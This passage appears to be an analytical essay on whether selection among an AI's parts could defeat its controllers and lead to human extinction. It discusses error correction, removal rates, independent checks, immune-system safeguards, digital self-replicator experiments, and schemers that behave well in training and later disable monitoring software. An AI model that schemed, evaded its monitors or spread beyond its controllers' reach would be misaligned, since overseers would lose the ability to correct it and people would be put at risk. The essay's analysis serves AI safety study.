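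*The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts Ellen's argument with the more familiar one of instrumental convergence, that an AI will seek things like power because they help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence depends on the AI having goals, whereas Ellen's argument is about selection on the AI's components, which could happen whatever the AI's goals were.

### The estimate of hundreds of years

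Ellen expects this process to cause human extinction in at most hundreds of years. Evolution took at least 3.4 billion years to produce a species that could kill everyone, but Ellen gives several reasons why it would go faster inside an AI. Code can spread between machines in much less time than an animal takes to breed, and learning produces changes that are far from random. These are good reasons to expect a faster process, but they don't show how fast it would be, and Ellen leaves calculating the rates to others. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop, but other discussions distracted them.

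Ellen's only figures come from a trend in energy use. Ellen says that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years, and that if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead (327 °C) in less than 400 years. A planet that hot would radiate nearly 200,000 times as much power as humanity now uses, so energy use would have to grow by about 3% a year for 400 years. But if it had grown at that rate for the past 1,000 years, all of humanity would have been using about three watts at the start, so growth must have been much slower for most of that time.

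The trend also covers all technology, and the heat would be just as deadly if nothing inside any AI ever evolved. So the estimate of hundreds of years has very little support, although the argument could be right about the direction of change even if it is wrong about the speed.

### Replacing a part and copying it

Selection can build on a difference between parts only if new parts inherit it. When a piece of hardware wears out, its replacement needn't inherit anything from it.

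Suppose a factory makes chips from a stored design. By chance, 1% of them last ten years on average and the rest last five. The long-lasting chips will eventually make up about 2% of those in use, because each stays in use twice as long. Their share then stops rising, because the factory still makes only 1% of its chips that way. If the factory instead replaced each failed chip with an exact copy of a randomly chosen working one, including its flaws, the long-lasting kind would grow from 1% to half of the chips in use in about 46 years and keep spreading.

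Ellen answers that existing hardware makes new hardware, so current configurations affect which ones come next. For example, a flaw in a chip that controls an etching machine might cause the machine to etch the same flaw into new chips. Such loops are possible but probably rare. It seems more likely that the AI would study which chips lasted and change the stored design to match. New chips would then inherit the improvement, but through a deliberate change that the AI had a chance to check.

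### Exact copies and learned changes

The LessWrong commenter who began this debate argued that error-correcting codes could remove the variation that selection needs. This is right for random errors in digital copies. A *checksum* is a short number that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. If a copy's checksum differs from the original's, the computer discards the copy and makes another. A randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of passing a 256-bit checksum. An AI that made a billion copies a second for a billion years would make about 3 × 10^25 copies, so it could expect no undetected errors even if every copy were damaged.

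Ellen agrees that a flipped bit is easy to correct by comparing it with a reference copy, but a learned change has no correct original to compare it with. When an AI learns something, it stores new code and calculates a new checksum, which will match even if the new code is harmful. Ellen adds that a neural network can contain a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and that finding such behaviours can be computationally infeasible.

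If copying is this accurate, the variation that selection acts on must come from learned changes, redesigned hardware and interactions between parts. Interactions can cause trouble even when every part works as intended. For example, a scheduler might give more computing time to programs with long queues of work, and some planning programs might add to their queues whenever they got more time. Those programs would gradually take computing time from the ones that finished their work.

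An AI could avoid all this by never changing. Ellen thinks such an AI would be too rigid to cope with the world and so could never become fully autonomous. One reader accepted that there must be a trade-off between stability and adaptability but asked where the limit lies. The answer matters because an AI might be able to learn enough to maintain itself while changing only in ways it can check, and Ellen doesn't show that this is impossible.

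### Why an advantage isn't enough

Ellen argues that denying evolution requires assuming that none of quadrillions of variants ever has a fitness advantage. That assumption would be unreasonable, but a variant with an advantage in copying itself can still disappear if the AI removes it faster than it spreads.

Let s be the rate at which each copy of a variant makes new copies, and r the rate at which the AI removes copies, whether through checks or ordinary replacement. After a time t, the expected number of copies is

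starting number × e^((s − r)t)

so the variant grows only if s is greater than r. Even then, a new variant may disappear by chance while it is rare. In a simple model where copying and removal happen at random at constant rates, a single copy has a chance of 1 − r/s of founding a lineage that lasts.

| Copying rate per year | Removal rate per year | Expected number after ten years, from 1,000 copies | Chance that one copy founds a lasting lineage |
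|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 18 | None |
| 10% | 9% | 1,105 | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 1,649 | 50% |

A variant that is bound to die out may still give rise to one that persists. If s is 10% and r is 50%, one copy leads to an average of 1.25 copies in total, including itself, before the lineage dies out. If s is 9.9% and r is 10%, the average is 100 copies, and each is another chance for a further change that evades removal. So a controller that removes copies only slightly faster than they spread is much less safe than one that removes them much faster.

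Variants also become easier to find as they spread. A controller that inspects 1,000 random parts a year will almost certainly miss a variant carried by one part per billion. But if 1% of parts carry it, the controller has a better than 99.99% chance of inspecting at least one. To keep spreading, the variant has to look harmless when inspected. Some variants really will be harmless, like most NOTCH1 clones in the lining of the mouth, and some will be improvements.

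### How many variants escape

The number of variants matters as much as the quality of the controller. Suppose an AI produces 10^15 independent variants. If each has one chance in 10^12 of escaping correction, about 1,000 will escape. If each has one chance in 10^20, the chance that any will escape is only about one in 100,000. Ellen is right that a very large system gives rare failures many chances to happen, but we can't predict whether any will happen without also knowing how likely each one is.

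Five independent checks that each miss one variant in 10,000 would together miss only one in 10^20. The main difficulty is making them independent. If all five were copies of one model with the same blind spots, together they would still miss one variant in 10,000, and 100 billion variants would get past them.

The outcome of an escape depends on how fast the variant spreads. If it started in one part out of 10^15 and grew by 10% a year, it would take about 300 years to reach 1% of the parts, which would give the controller plenty of time to find it. A software variant that doubled every hour would reach 1% in under two days.

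### How much control is enough

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that the control a superintelligent AI would need to preserve its goals is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available to any system". A commenter agreed that this was the crux but found the argument only plausible, and thought that any proof probably assumed infinite time, in which everything possible happens. In the commenter's view, the problem would arise sooner only in an "incompetent superintelligence" that had devoted too little of its processing to looking for the effects it needed to control.

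Ellen replies to objections like this by comparing the AI's intelligence with the effects of its parts. A more capable AI can model more of the world, but it also acts on the world in more ways, and its controller has to detect, model and correct the results. Some programs are so irregular that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. According to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no general method can determine for any given program whether it has a given kind of behaviour.

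These limits are real but don't settle the matter. Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, but a controller could refuse to run any program it couldn't check. A controller also doesn't need to predict every effect to keep conditions within a safe range. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules, and an AI could likewise monitor the oxygen and temperature people need and shut down whatever was changing them. This would fail if the damage were too fast or irreversible, or if the controller itself had changed. Ellen would need to show that such failures are likely, but so far has mostly asserted it.

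The last step of the argument is that hardware tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, and that making it requires extreme conditions, such as heating silicon ore to 1,400 °C. One reader answered that people and automated systems correct failures in chip factories before they build up enough to kill everyone. Ellen replied that those factories also depend on workers and a human economy, so a factory that harmed too many people would stop running. This limit would not apply to an AI that did all the work itself.

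That is a good reply, and probably the strongest part of Ellen's case. But chip factories already keep extreme heat and toxic chemicals in closed spaces, so the whole planet wouldn't necessarily become unlivable. Selection would favour spreading those conditions only if that helped some variant spread and nothing stopped it.

### An unchanging core

Several readers have proposed that an AI could have an unchanging core that contains its goals and controls everything else. The core could keep many copies of itself and correct any that differed. Ellen and Landry object that this leads to an infinite regress, because something has to correct the errors in the core, and something else has to correct the errors in that.

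Random faults don't create a regress, because copies can check each other. Suppose three copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of developing a fault on any given day, and every night any copy that disagrees with the other two is replaced. The majority fails only if at least two copies develop faults on the same day. The chance of that happening within 500 years is about one in two million.

But if all three copies have the same mistake in their goals, they will match and the mistake will remain. A fixed core may also behave differently as things change around it. For example, a core with an instruction to protect people might rely on a separate model, which keeps learning, to recognise them. If that model changes what it counts as a person, the core's behaviour will change even though the core itself has not. The core would also have to contain a way of checking the model, which would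 make the core larger and harder to get right the first time.

### An artificial immune system

The LessWrong commenter hoped that a supervising AI could act as an immune system, but thought it would fail if self-replication got past it even once. This fear is too pessimistic about variants that spread slowly, because the supervising AI can still catch them after they escape, but it may be about right for fast ones.

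Ellen's main objection is that selection would work against this immune system. Animals evolved immune systems because animals that had them left more offspring. An AI's immune system would protect people, often to the AI's disadvantage. Ellen compares it to a faulty immune system that kills helpful gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove it. The variants it attacked might also be useful to the AI and spread by cooperating with its other parts.

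This objection is stronger if there are many AIs, because those with weaker safeguards could outgrow the rest. In a single AI, the safeguards would disappear only if parts that escaped them spread at the expense of parts that didn't. Similarly, in the body, cells that lose TP53 escape a restraint on their growth. But each cell can lose that gene because it carries its own copy. Engineers could put an AI's safeguards on separate hardware that the inspected parts couldn't alter, so that no part could escape them by changing itself. That hardware would also wear out, so the AI would still have to make replacements without introducing the same flaws.

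### Programs that evolved inside one computer

Researchers have observed natural selection inside a single computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that could copy itself. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also flipped bits at random to create variation.

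Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions that Tierra ran. One kind arose when a single flipped bit changed a marker in the middle of a program into the marker for its end. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45 into its offspring. The offspring lacked the copying routine but could run a neighbour's, because Tierra let programs run each other's code but not overwrite it. Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way round it. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves.

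Ray found that evolution could continue without random bit flips once the community was complex enough, because faulty copying by parasites moved pieces of code between programs. This supports Ellen's point that variation can come from interactions. But Ray had designed Tierra's language so that programs written in it could evolve easily. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program, so he doubted that computer viruses could evolve. An AI that deliberately rewrites its own code would be much less limited by this, because it can choose changes that work.

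Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. In each round, they joined the strings in pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated the two halves. Nothing rewarded copying or any other behaviour, but self-copying programs took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often with random mutation switched off.

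The experiment also shows how easily a rare self-copier is lost. When the researchers added one working self-copier to a random mixture, self-copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared even after billions of program runs. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

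The 2024 paper concluded that self-copiers arose mostly through programs interacting and modifying themselves. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), from the same Google team, revised this after developing a direct test for self-copying. The original system went through about 5 million programs before it found its first self-copier, and drawing strings completely at random took 29 million. But drawing random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction was necessary only for a self-copier to spread. So the choice of programming language and starting material can make replicators much rarer or more common, and an AI's designers would have some control over both.

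Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task for 32-byte programs in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. Programs that correctly solved a mathematical problem were more likely to interact with others, but the researchers never copied a program themselves. The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of tasks solved fell as they displaced programs that solved them. Later, a more compact kind that had room to both copy itself and solve problems took over, and the number of tasks solved rose again. When the researchers removed the instruction that this kind relied on, another compact kind still evolved, but more slowly.

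Ellen could cite both results, since copying at first displaced the work the designers rewarded, and blocking one way of copying led to another. But the reward also helped the useful self-copiers win. No controller in these experiments looked for self-copiers and removed them, so the experiments can't show whether a capable controller would succeed.

### Selection by a training objective

Programs in these experiments spread by copying themselves, whereas a designer's objective determines which patterns inside an AI model become stronger during training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* in 2025 to predict what motivations training produces. It treats training as selection among *cognitive patterns*, which are the goals, habits and other things inside an AI that drive its behaviour. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes in training give it influence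 when people later use the AI.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, describes three kinds of pattern that could do well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or the influence that comes with being selected, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want long-term power for some other goal, and behave well in training so as to keep their influence.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as flattering the user.

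At their best, all three would behave identically in training, so training couldn't select between them. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training multiplies a pattern's share of control by the reward it earns, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A pattern that earns 25% more than the rest would go from 1% to half of the total in about 21 rounds. But if a schemer and a kludge earned the same reward, the ratio between their shares would never change. They could still behave very differently after training. A schemer might disable the software that monitors it, while a kludge would probably go on flattering people.

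This differs from Ellen's argument in what makes a pattern successful. In training, a tendency to copy itself helps a pattern only if copying earns reward. In a self-maintaining AI, anything that led to more copies would help, whether or not a designer wanted it. Training can produce an AI with a goal of spreading, but it does so through a reward that engineers chose and can change.

The difference may shrink once an AI is in use. The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations. It also predicts that motivations will change during use, especially as instances get better at communicating, remembering and learning. For example, if instances share a set of notes and decide which to keep, a note that persuades them to pass it on could spread even if it makes their work worse. That would be the kind of selection Ellen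 describes, inside one AI system and without worn-out hardware.

### Whether a singleton is exempt

One of Ellen's readers asked why a superintelligence would evolve if nothing threatened it. It could evolve because its parts could still spread at different rates. A singleton, a system with no rivals, avoids selection only to the extent that it prevents differences between its parts from being inherited or removes variants faster than they spread.

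But having no rivals makes this easier, because safeguards take time and computing power. If safeguards limited one AI's growth to 8% a year and a rival without them grew by 10%, the rival would be about six times as large after a century, assuming they started equal. A singleton could accept the slower growth indefinitely. Linsefors therefore had good reason to think several competing AIs would be worse in this respect.

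Linsefors pointed out that a singleton also has a disadvantage. If selection ruined the only AI protecting people, no other could take over, whereas when someone dies of cancer, the disease normally dies too and other people survive. The body's defences also evolved over many generations in which animals with worse defences left fewer offspring, while a singleton would have to get its own defences right without that history.

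It could test them in simulations. One reader suggested running 10,000, each covering 100,000 years, to see whether anything broke through. If nothing did, the AI could be about 95% confident that the chance of failure over that period was below 3 in 10,000, provided the simulations included everything that could go wrong.
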